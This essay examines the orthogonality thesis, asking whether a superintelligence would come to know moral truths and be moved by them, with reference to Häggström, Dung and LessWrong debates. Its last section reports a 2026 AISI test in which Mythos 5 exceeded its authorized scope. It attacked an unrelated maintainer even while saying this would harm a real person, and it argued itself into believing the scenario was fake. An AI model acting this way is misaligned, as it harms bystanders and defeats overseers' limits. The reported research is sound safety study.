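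This is too quick, because Müller and Cannon were not making a claim about Go, and a machine that understands English could know what they meant. Häggström anticipates this complaint and has a better answer. If "negative utility" means something that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as more suffering than pleasure in the world, the machine could see that the claim is true and still not care.

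He is less convincing about humans. He suggests that we revise our goals so readily because we are confused about what we want, whereas the paperclip maximizer sees its goal clearly. Some people who change their lives are confused, but a man who gives up a profitable business after finding out what it does to his customers may understand himself perfectly well. To call him confused, we would have to assume that reasons can't properly change a final goal, which Kantians deny.

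Häggström admits that most of his reasoning fails if three conditions all hold: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He also admits to some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not see that other goals were worthier. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, maximizing paperclips had never really been its goal. He now says that this answer assumes an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which may not be possible if the Tall Order is true.

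He is skeptical about the Tall Order but doesn't put its probability at zero. Suppose someone thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is false, AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping us out. Even if the Tall Order's truth would remove the danger completely, the overall risk is still 7 per cent (0.7 × 10 per cent). So someone can be quite unsure about the metaethics and still have reason to take AI risk seriously.

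A machine that obeyed the true morality might not be safe for us. Häggström notes that Bostrom, in his book, considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that followed this morality would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between one true goal and complete freedom, in which a self-revising AI might eventually settle on any of several goals, depending on where it started. Its designers could then choose a starting point that leads to one of the better ones.

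### What happens to Kant's claim

Nobody in this exchange has shown that a fully rational agent could turn people into paperclips. A Kantian can accept nshepperd's program and Bostrom's missing faculty, and add that the machine they describe is not rational in the relevant sense. That reply preserves the claim that morality binds all rational agents, but the claim then gives no reason to expect a powerful machine to behave well unless the machine has the missing faculty.

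Yudkowsky thinks it makes no difference to AI safety which machines we call intelligent or reasonable. A machine that can build structures around a star to capture its energy would be just as powerful if philosophers decided that its goals made it unintelligent. He also denies that the orthogonality thesis is an argument for moral relativism. If we watched a paperclip maximizer take someone apart, we would learn that this leads to more paperclips, but not whether it is right or justified. So someone who relies on this answer can't also present the machine as a counterexample to Kant.

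*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press' blog, accepts that a machine could be extremely good at satisfying its desires without being rational in the Kantian sense. But it argues that a machine could be *reliably* friendly to us only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer, and that this would make it a rational agent. If Kantians are right, the values of such machines would eventually converge, perhaps on some higher purpose to which humans don't matter, so trying to make AI friendly might leave us worse off.

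The first part of this argument is plausible but not certain, since a machine might learn to protect people by predicting very accurately what harms them. The second part doesn't apply well to Kant, because if his argument succeeds, every rational agent must treat rational beings, including us, as ends. The danger is more serious for realists who think reason discovers moral truths but don't know in advance what those truths are.

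## Would a mind that knew the moral truth be moved by it?

A mind can accept a moral claim without acting on it, so an argument could convince an AI that killing people is wrong and still not stop it from killing them. Commenters on LessWrong separated accepting a claim from being moved by it in a thread that opened in March 2013. One observed that anyone will agree that 13 push-ups is a prime number of push-ups, but hardly anyone will do 13 push-ups as a result. Learning that drunk driving could kill someone does change what many people do, because they already dislike killing people. A mind without that dislike could accept the same fact and treat it as a curiosity. The commenter said that "compelling", in this debate, should mainly mean motivationally compelling.

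That November another commenter applied the distinction to the paperclip maximizer. If it is rational enough, you can convince it that killing people is evil in Yudkowsky's sense of the word, but no amount of rationality will make it stop doing things that are evil in that sense.

The push-up example shows that some true beliefs fail to motivate people, but not that a *moral* belief could. Motivational internalists accept that judging a number to be prime comes with no urge to produce it, but they think that judging an act to be wrong comes with a motive to avoid it. They would therefore deny that the paperclip maximizer has sincerely judged killing to be evil.

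Commenters in the March thread also disagreed about where moral motives come from. One said that a reasoning engine built without any ethical system would have no reason to care about ethics. Another, PrawnOfFate, asked for evidence that ethics is a separate module rather than part of general reasoning. The first commenter answered that an ethical system has innate values among its axioms, and that a system built on the premise that happiness is good can't prove that premise. This commenter thought that humans' convergence on some values tells us as little about minds in general as the fact that most humans have two hands.

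### From moral truth to moral motivation

If internalism is true, it seems to offer a short route from intelligence to good behavior. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered moral realism as a possible weakness in Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would want. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), sets out the resulting argument roughly as follows:

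1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

Häggström did not endorse the conclusion. He questioned Bostrom's account on four grounds, one of which was moral realism, and called his criticisms "far from conclusive".

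The argument is not valid as it stands, because a superintelligence may not know every truth that some minds can know. If nobody can understand why agony is bad without having felt pain, then a machine that feels nothing can't know that it is bad, however well it reasons, even though people can. Commenters made a similar point about *how many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post that treated realism and internalism together as equivalent to the denial of Bostrom's thesis. One noted that an objectively correct morality could exist without every powerful optimizer believing in it.

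A machine might also avoid learning the moral truth. If a paperclip maximizer suspected that moral knowledge would change what it wants, it would expect moral inquiry to result in fewer paperclips. It would then have the same reason to avoid moral inquiry that it has to protect its goal from any other change. People sometimes avoid moral knowledge too, as when someone who loves bacon declines to watch a film about pig farms.

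The obvious repair is to add that any superintelligence would learn the moral truths and judge accordingly. For this to work, some of those truths must be about what the machine itself ought to do. *Against Coercion* (2026), a recent statement of the realist's hope, limits its claim to an AI that is "a genuine moral agent". A machine that was not a moral agent might know that murder is wrong for people and correctly judge that it had no duties itself.

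With these additions the argument is valid, but it shows only that the machine would have *some* motivation to act morally. Internalism implies only what *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls "at least a minimal motivation". A man who judges that he ought to visit his mother in hospital may feel a real pull to go but still stay at home to watch football.

The planner choosing between buying steel wire and stripping a hospital expected 90,000 paperclips from the wire and 140,000 from the hospital. If it now sincerely judges that stripping the hospital is wrong, and this gives it a motive as strong as its desire for 10,000 paperclips, it will still prefer the hospital plan, by 130,000 to 90,000. The moral motive would have to be stronger than its desire for 50,000 paperclips to change the decision, and a motive of that strength would be too weak if the hospital held ten times as much steel.

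Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order closes this gap with a stronger form of internalism, on which moral knowledge *compels* action. Häggström remarks in a footnote that this would make the universe beautifully benign, because its laws would guarantee that anything intelligent enough would strive for the good. But the stronger form is much harder to believe, because people seem to do things they sincerely think are wrong. A defender would have to explain why greater intelligence would prevent this.

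*Against Coercion* has the same problem. It predicts that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also says that we can break moral rules, unlike physical laws, and that we deserve praise and blame only because we can. If that is true of all moral agents, such an AI could know the rules and still break them. The paper's more cautious claim is easier to defend. It says that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values.

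### What counts as a moral judgment

Dung grants that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate, but argues that this gives us no assurance. In his view, internalism is a claim about what must be true before we can say that someone has made a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause.

Even if moral judgments motivate by definition, a machine can still say that killing is wrong and go on killing. We just can't say that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Similarly, every bachelor is unmarried by definition, but that doesn't mean a bachelor named Fred won't get married on Saturday. It means only that we will have to stop calling him a bachelor once he does.

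Dung supports this reading by pointing to how internalists treat amoralists. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives other people good advice, but has no motivation to do what she says she ought to do. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she means what she says. Some follow R. M. Hare in holding that she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, and others hold that she is not really competent with moral terms. On all these accounts, her judgments fail to be genuine because they lack a connection with motivation, not because she lacks intelligence. Dung calls the case of a superintelligence like this "not comforting."

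If the machine did make sincere moral judgments, the repaired argument would still work, but Dung undermines our reason for expecting it to make them. It seemed obvious that a superintelligence would know the moral truth because we pictured it passing every ethics exam. Those exams don't test whether the machine is moved by its answers, and internalism applies only if it is.

Not every internalist has to accept Dung's reading. An internalist could hold that understanding a moral truth produces a motive that wasn't there before, much as understanding a joke can make a person laugh. That would be a prediction about what happens inside a machine that works through a moral argument. But the usual reasons for internalism give this prediction little support, because they concern when to use the word "judgment". For example, we are reluctant to call someone's moral judgment sincere if it never affects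 what they do.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, according to which a moral judgment necessarily motivates a person who meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal by human standards, and whether it is practically rational depends on what "rational" includes. If thin rationality is enough, the paperclip maximizer meets the condition, and the internalist must explain why coherent planning would turn a judgment about wrongness into a motive. If the condition requires thick rationality, the paperclip maximizer doesn't meet it, so we can't infer from conditional internalism how it will behave.

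*Meta-ethics and AI* points out that an externalist can believe that an AI could commit to a course of action on the basis of its moral judgments, even if those judgments don't motivate it by themselves. The motivation would have to come from something else, such as a standing goal of doing whatever it judges to be right. Engineers would then have to give the AI both good moral judgment and that goal.

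### What philosophers believe

Dung notes that the argument's premises are reasonably popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest poll of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent anti-realism. They were almost evenly divided on motivation, with 41 per cent for internalism and 45 per cent for externalism. The survey had no question on whether anyone can know moral truths, but Dung says that skepticism about such knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates.

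The argument depends on both realism and internalism, and fewer people hold both views than hold either one. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks being a realist clearly makes someone more likely to be an externalist, in which case the true figure is lower.

Philosophers in general were also split. Of the 1,429 who answered the question about moral motivation in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 41 per cent favored internalism and 39 per cent externalism, while 12 per cent were undecided. Among comparable departments, support for internalism had fallen from 35 to 30 per cent since the first survey in 2009, and support for externalism had risen from 30 to 33 per cent. The 2020 survey appears to be the most recent of its kind.

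The LessWrong post about philosophers' opinions used the 2009 answers to estimate that 66 per cent of philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis. It counted everyone with a definite opinion as accepting the thesis unless they were both a realist and an internalist. This is not a good measure, because Bostrom only introduced the thesis under that name in 2012, and because a philosopher can be a realist and an internalist while doubting that every intelligent machine would discover the moral truth. A commenter also suspected that many respondents had only humans in mind when they endorsed internalism. The post's author accepted the criticisms and said the right figure could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

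### Could a machine predict us without learning morality?

A LessWrong writer thought Bostrom had conceded too little, and argued that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of possible goals. The writer asked which goals a machine could excel at achieving without the faculty Bostrom described for comprehending moral truths, and argued that any plan with a large effect on people requires accurately predicting what they will do.

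A machine that planned to turn the Earth into paperclips would have to outwit us, because we would try very hard to stop it. To outwit us, it would have to understand us, and our behavior depends partly on our morals. In learning to predict us, it would learn the moral truths, and since these motivate whoever understands them, it would change its plans. The writer warned readers to expect some motivated reasoning here, and said the argument doesn't cover harm too subtle or remote for people to notice in time, or a machine powerful enough to ignore what people do. The writer added that a merely implicit grasp of moral truth might not motivate.

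This argument is ingenious because it makes moral knowledge useful for making paperclips, so a machine could not safely ignore the subject. But to predict people's behavior, a machine has to know what they *believe* is right, which may differ from what is right. A historian can explain why a village tried a woman for witchcraft by learning what the villagers believed about witches, without needing to know any truths about witches or becoming afraid of them.

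The writer could answer that moral beliefs are different because they respond to moral facts. Perhaps people turned against slavery partly because they came to see that it was wrong. In that case, a machine that knew the moral truth might better predict which present practices our grandchildren will condemn. Even so, it could store this knowledge as a forecast of what humans will conclude after more reflection. An internalist wouldn't count such a forecast as a moral judgment, so it needn't motivate the machine.

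### Would greater intelligence reveal what is worth wanting?

A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true, and it relies less on the need to predict humans. Its author thinks a machine far more intelligent than any human would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The author sees instrumental rationality as just one part of general rationality, and argues that we have no more reason to expect a superintelligence to be rational only about means than to expect it to be rational about everything except black holes.

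The essay also compares moral truths with those of mathematics and logic. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that no bachelor can be married. We can't see or touch such truths, but we learn them by reasoning. The author asks why a machine that can discover them would miss the truth that suffering is bad.

One commenter replied that someone who believes in married bachelors contradicts himself, whereas false moral views don't seem incoherent. The commenter compared possible beliefs to a huge spider web with many clusters, each a coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a mind along a strand towards greater coherence, but nothing marks out the cluster that contains the moral truth, so a mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. The author answered that reasoning not only makes our beliefs coherent but can also let us grasp deep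 truths that we had no hint of before.

The author's account fits some moral discoveries quite well. A person can read about the lives of factory-farmed animals and come to see a practice that had never troubled her as wrong. But most people who change their minds this way already cared about suffering and learned that there was more of it than they had thought. It is harder to find a clear case of someone who had no such concern and reasoned their way into it.

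A similar distinction helps answer an objection the essay quotes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He said that anyone who really accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. But education could improve people because nearly all of them start with some concern for others that new knowledge can direct. The thesis implies only that education might not improve a mind that starts without any such concern.

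Aaronson also found it odd that a paperclip maximizer would master moral philosophy to deceive us but never use it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial," he wrote. That seems a reasonable attitude towards machines that nobody has built yet, and it is compatible with Bostrom's claim about what is possible.

The essay's author believes that knowledge would overcome even a very strong built-in desire for paperclips, just as humans have learned through reflection to reject some of the instincts evolution gave them. Dung suggests instead that a machine's final goal might be like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this comparison, since they refuse food because of their convictions. But they usually still want to eat, and they hold out because something else matters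 more to them. A machine that wants only paperclips has no competing motive, unless moral knowledge can supply one.

The author suggests one way such a mind might be moved. A machine that experienced pleasure would see that pleasure is more worth having than paperclips. A machine that had never felt pleasure might try it, just as we would want to try an unknown experience that many aliens told us was the best thing there is. We probably would, since we are curious and already want good experiences. But the paperclip maximizer would try pleasure only if it expected to make more paperclips as a result, and a warning that pleasure might change its priorities would be a good reason for it not to.

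Another commenter thought the essay was wrong about the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. He knows what pain is like and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. If his preference is irrational, more intelligence won't fix it, because he has no further fact to learn. To assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would also be rational in this sense is to assume that the orthogonality thesis is false. I think this is right about the man as Parfit described him. A realist could insist that he is missing one fact, that he has a reason to care, but would still need to show that more intelligence would lead him to discover it and that it would then move him.

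The essay's author gave the thesis a probability of about 50 per cent and did not claim to have refuted it. The author was still very worried about AI, and put the chance that it will end humanity at about 8 per cent.

### Is the unmoved machine missing some knowledge?

Realists think that moral judgments are beliefs and that some of them are true. If Dung is right that the paperclip maximizer can't sincerely make moral judgments, then there are truths it doesn't believe. A child who sincerely judges that it is wrong to hurt the cat would know something that the machine doesn't. It seems strange to call such a machine a superintelligence, since morality is surely one of the domains in which a superintelligence should surpass us.

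We could respond by refusing to call a machine a superintelligence unless it makes sincere moral judgments and has at least some motive to act on them. But changing what we call a machine wouldn't protect us from it. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity even if it surpassed us only in some strategically important domains, and so wasn't a superintelligence. A machine that was brilliant at engineering, persuasion and war could do that even if it knew very little about right and wrong.

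It is also unclear how much the machine's ignorance would limit what it can do. Imagine two machines that give the same correct answer to every question about what is right. The first answers sincerely, while the second, when it calls an act right, means only that the act fits the first machine's standard. If a plan depends on whether an act is wrong, for instance because a perfectly moral guard will refuse to take part in a wrong act, both machines can work out the answer. The second may lack a belief, but it is hard to name a task it would fail as a result.

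This comparison assumes that a machine could get all the answers right without caring about any of them. The philosopher Peter Railton gives some reason to doubt that. According to Dung, he suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other relevant features may depend on each other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two abilities develop together, engineers might be unable to remove moral responsiveness from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence.

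Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not abilities. Even if every superintelligence were excellent at moral reasoning, the thesis would hold as long as a superintelligence might not care about the results. This is a good answer if Railton means skill in reaching moral conclusions. It is weaker if responding to a morally relevant feature includes being moved by it, as when the sight of someone's distress makes a person want to help. The evidence would then bear on motives too, though evidence about how human brains develop may be a poor guide to machines that learn differently.

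PrawnOfFate had made a cruder version of the point in 2013, arguing that sociopaths are less rational than other people because of their extra egocentric bias. Another commenter suspected that PrawnOfFate was measuring rationality by how well it led to a morality PrawnOfFate already accepted. We could avoid that problem by testing people on tasks unrelated to morality, such as learning from punishment in a card game. If psychopaths did worse, that would be independent evidence of a connection between rationality and morality, though a psychopath who did well would show that the connection isn't necessary.

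*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. According to the paper, classical decision theory takes this separation for granted by representing what an agent knows and what it wants with independent variables. This is a fair warning against inferring the separation from the mathematics, since a theory can describe two things separately even if nobody can build one without the other. But the warning doesn't show that building one without the other is impossible.

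According to Dung, an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a machine needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current methods of training AI give some reason to doubt that it does, but he leaves open whether the very broad abilities a superintelligence would need require such goals.

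## Are the AI systems people build likely to be open to moral argument?

A mind that ignores every moral argument may be possible without being a mind that anyone is likely to build. TheAncientGeek pressed this point on LessWrong in November 2013, complaining that Yudkowsky's defenders kept answering a claim about minds picked at random. The people who ask why an advanced AI couldn't work out morality for itself assume that it will come from a realistic research project, run by people who are not malicious and who reasonably succeed. TheAncientGeek's argument has three premises:

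1. Many possible minds are rational and open to persuasion.
2. AI research aims to build minds of that kind.
3. Morality is something a mind can work out, or that someone can put to it in a persuasive argument.

If all three premises are true, a successful project would probably produce an AI that people could reason with about right and wrong. TheAncientGeek found it odd that critics had concentrated on the first, the most likely of the three, and had hardly argued against the third, the most contentious.

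The complaint about random minds is fair. Only a tiny fraction of the roughly 141 trillion possible ten-letter strings are English words, but someone trying to type a ten-letter word usually succeeds. Similarly, we can infer little from the huge number of possible minds about the next one a laboratory will produce.

### What developers and environments rule out

A commenter called Unknown had said something similar in 2008, under *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. Programmers will not write an arbitrary mind, Unknown argued. They will give it assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable, so it will reach conclusions that they find acceptable too. Unknown even doubted that an AI would need any special ethical programming. The human brain, on this view, uses the same machinery to judge that murder is wrong as it uses to judge that 6 times 7 is 49, and the first AI designers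 will imitate the brain. (Unknown soon came back to change 49 to 42. The slip was easy to correct because everyone agrees on how to check a multiplication.)

Another reader, prase, answered that reasoning needs moral premises, and that anyone who can build an AI that says murder is wrong can also build one that says the opposite and is no less intelligent. Unknown more or less agreed, but replied that nobody would want to build the second one.

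Other readers, including Phil Goetz, thought the environment would help narrow the range of likely minds. One commenter went further and suggested that some ethical systems are attractors, states that many different starting points lead to. The "right" decision would then be whichever one best helped the mind to persist and grow. The commenter added that this might not be good for humanity. The environment could rule out most kinds of mind and still leave dangerous ones, so this narrowing supports TheAncientGeek's position only if the remaining minds are open to moral argument.

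### Aiming and missing

Said Achmiz disputed the second premise. He argued that building a general AI is hard and that nobody knows how to give one precisely the properties they want, so it seemed absurd to him to assume that researchers will build persuadable minds just because they intend to.

TheAncientGeek replied that the alternative, building friendliness directly into the machine, could also fail, and would do more damage if it did. TheAncientGeek argued that an AI that turned out merely irrational would be about as dangerous as David Icke, the British conspiracy theorist, and that people who warn about AI need to show a significant probability of disaster. Otherwise, on this view, they are relying on Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action now by citing a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

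That is a reasonable demand, but the comparison with Icke assumes that an AI that can't be persuaded will also be bad at getting what it wants. The planner that preferred to strip the hospital was good at planning and still ignored the nurse. Developers are also much more likely to catch incompetence than indifference to moral argument. Suppose 20 of 100 prototypes are incompetent and another 20 are competent but indifferent to moral argument. The developers will scrap the first 20 because they don't work. The other 20 will pass every test of skill and may also pass a written ethics exam, so some could reach the public.

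### Does morality come with the training?

Desrtopa, another commenter in the 2013 discussion, did argue against the third premise, citing Yudkowsky's parable about creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the right sizes. Desrtopa thought that minds probably don't drift towards what we call morality unless they developed in roughly the way ours did.

TheAncientGeek replied that agents who live together need morality. Desrtopa accepted that something like human morality would probably arise in agents whose intelligence developed in such a society, but denied that an agent formed elsewhere would acquire it on joining one. An agent formed in a society where it was much stronger than everyone else might instead develop a "conqueror morality" and work out how much it could extract from the others while keeping them enslaved and productive.

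TheAncientGeek then suggested raising AIs in simulated societies and choosing them from societies that had avoided mass slaughter. One reply was that this turns the problem of making an AI that won't kill you into the problem of making a society of AIs that won't kill you. Another was that the survivors might blame humans for culling their neighbors. The first reply is stronger, because a simulated society could be peaceful only because its members were evenly matched, and they would no longer be evenly matched after one of them gained power over us.

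Language models, which none of these commenters had in mind, make Desrtopa's point less decisive. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models learn human moral concepts without anything like a human childhood or evolutionary history. They therefore have the vocabulary and many of the distinctions that moral argument needs, but the conclusions of a moral argument may not guide what they do.

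If Railton's 2020 hypothesis that moral and general learning depend on each other is right, AI systems are more likely to be open to moral argument. Researchers who aimed only at general competence would get some moral responsiveness along with it, and Achmiz's worry about missing would be much weaker. But many people with the cognitive deficits that Railton cites in psychopaths still plan, deceive and earn a living. A machine that lost a tenth of its ability along with its moral responsiveness could still do great harm.

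Dung's other answer to Railton appeals to reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded ones. Developers choose what earns the reward. They can give a program one point for each chess game it wins, or one for each it loses, and the same procedure will make it skillful at either. Dung concludes that reinforcement learning can make a system skillful at earning almost any reward, so skill doesn't seem to depend on having particular goals.

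This is good evidence about narrow tasks such as chess, but weaker evidence about a system that has to run a company or outwit a government, since nobody has trained one of those from scratch on a reward for paperclips. A defender of Railton could also point out that rewarding a system for something doesn't make that thing its final goal. By the same reasoning, a developer who rewards honesty and kindness can't be sure that the system cares about either.

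### Would competition weed out foolish goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from 30 April 2026, revives the idea that real conditions favor some minds over others. It argues that when self-improving agents compete in rich environments, those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent should have an advantage over those with a narrow, fixed goal. It concedes that no argument is valid for every mind, that paperclip maximizers are possible, and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality.

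The main reason the post gives is that a narrow goal takes extra work to keep. "Paperclip" is a rough human category for bits of bent wire. A machine built to make paperclips has to keep translating that category into new terms as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival whose goal is simply greater capability has to do neither. The post also cites humans as a sign that goals broaden as intelligence grows, since our urge to explore the next valley has grown into an urge to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

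The usual answer is that a paperclip maximizer can pursue intelligence as a means, and will do so about as well as a rival machine that values it for its own sake. According to the post, this is true of behavior in the short run, but the translation overhead of pursuing intelligence as a means will matter over time. How long that takes depends on the machines' growth rates and starting resources. Suppose the rival increases its resources by 10 per cent a year and the paperclip maximizer, because of this overhead, by 9.9 per cent. If the paperclip maximizer starts with ten times as much, the rival needs more than 2,500 years to catch up, and it won't catch up at all if the paperclip maximizer destroys it first.

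The post acknowledges that an early winner might lock in its goal, and calls this "the real crux". It replies that a machine with no rivals still has to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises, all of which reward intelligence. That seems true, but a machine can do all of these things in order to make paperclips. And without rivals, it no longer matters much if the machine does them slightly less efficiently than another would have.

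In the comments, a reader objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could build, not which ones competition would favor. That is true of Bostrom's version, but TheAncientGeek had been asking which minds are likely, so the post is at least relevant to that question. Another reader doubted that competition favors intelligence so reliably, since ants have done extremely well without much of it.

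To its credit, the post lists findings that would count against its argument, including capable models that keep their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes greatly, and narrow agents that routinely beat agents seeking intelligence. It is not yet clear whether either happens.

If the post is right, the machines that win would care about intelligence and might be cold and "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". Such a machine would be open to arguments about how to think better. Someone who wanted it to spare a city would have to show that the city was useful for its thinking, which is much like telling the steel planner about the hospital's guards. This kind of selection is a reason to doubt the paperclip maximizer as a forecast, but it doesn't support TheAncientGeek's third premise.

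### Where would an open-minded AI end up?

An AI could be fully open to moral argument and still reach conclusions we would hate. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, posted on LessWrong on 6 April 2026, asks whether minds that keep improving their moral views would all end up with the same views. It defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by that position's own standards.

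The post accepts that reality rules out some positions. If markets are the correct solution to a problem, a government that tries something else will probably give it up eventually. The post mentions Chinese officials advising Cuba to introduce market reforms. Consistency rules out other positions. The post's example is a dispute in Chinese philosophy about whether human nature is good. One view, which the post calls Confucian, is that people are naturally bad and ritual improves them. Another, which it loosely calls Taoist, is that people are naturally good and ritual spoils them. Both views are consistent. It makes less sense to say that people are bad but nothing could improve them, or that they are good but should defer to ritual whenever it conflicts with their nature.

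That leaves two coherent positions. More knowledge about human beings might settle which is right, but the disagreement could also come from preference, with one side valuing self-expression and the other perfection. If a superintelligent Taoist and a superintelligent Confucian would each decide to stay as they are after examining everything, then reflection has at least two endpoints, and the future depends on which of the two agents gains power.

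The post's case for more than one endpoint rests partly on a suspicion that there are no universally compelling arguments. A mind with a little grey man inside refutes the idea that some argument persuades everyone, but it doesn't show that two careful, well-informed reasoners would keep disagreeing. Smith's imaginary philosophers Shinger and Shcanlon come closer to showing this, as does the post's own best example. In that example, one reasoner concludes that preventing suffering matters above all and that the universe should therefore contain no life, while another concludes that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows. Each view seems consistent, though nobody has shown that both would survive unlimited reflection.

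If there are several endpoints, the third premise is too vague to establish TheAncientGeek's conclusion. There might be a persuasive moral argument for every starting point, each leading to a different endpoint. The post suggests that American and Chinese developers might still build AIs that reach the same endpoint, since the two societies may share enough of their starting values. But it also suggests, as a guess, that we are close to the dividing lines between endpoints, in which case small differences in what developers build could matter a great deal.

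### Do current models act on the moral judgments they state?

Since 2013 it has become possible to test a small part of this on real systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had internet access, and the testers had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had authorized in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm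 resulted.

AISI's researchers then replayed that case, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They either let the model carry on in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

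After about four additions, on average, of facts that made an attack wrong, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. But even with all 16 additions, it went on attacking or preparing to attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

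Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to carry out an unauthorized attack in 60 per cent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or less. When they held back, five of the models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never carried out an attack, but it might if those obstacles were removed.

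These results are relevant to TheAncientGeek's second premise. Anthropic trains its models to avoid harming people, and Mythos 5 could usually recognize the harm when asked about it, if it had enough information. It was also competent, not the bungling failure that TheAncientGeek expected. The researchers suggest that the training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, Achmiz was right that developers trying to build a system that acts on moral reasons can end up with one that mostly talks about them.

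We can't infer from these results how often this will happen. They come from hacking exercises with safeguards off, and the researchers offer no evidence about other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its behavior in the simulated scenarios is hard to interpret. Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, which might mean the company had fixed part of the problem. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. No one tried to argue Mythos 5 out of the attack, since the replays tested whether it would act on a judgment it was already willing to state.

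The behavior of Mythos 5 can't show what a fully rational agent would do, because the model was plainly not one. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was part of a simulation, and every one supported a conclusion that would let the model finish its task. Mythos 5 sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although it had been in use only since June of that year. It also argued that responsible test designers would never send it after a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. It used a moral premise that should have stopped the attack as a reason to think that nobody would get hurt.

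The researchers say this is probably motivated reasoning. They suspect, on evidence they describe as indirect, that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model complete its tasks. An agent that handles evidence this way lacks even thin rationality. Kant could judge it as he would a man who persuades himself that the wallet he found has no owner. An internalist could add that the model's answers to the researchers' questions were never sincere moral judgments. The better behavior of Opus 5.5 doesn't support Kant either, since its developers trained it to avoid harm, and a model can learn to do that whether or not reason requires it.
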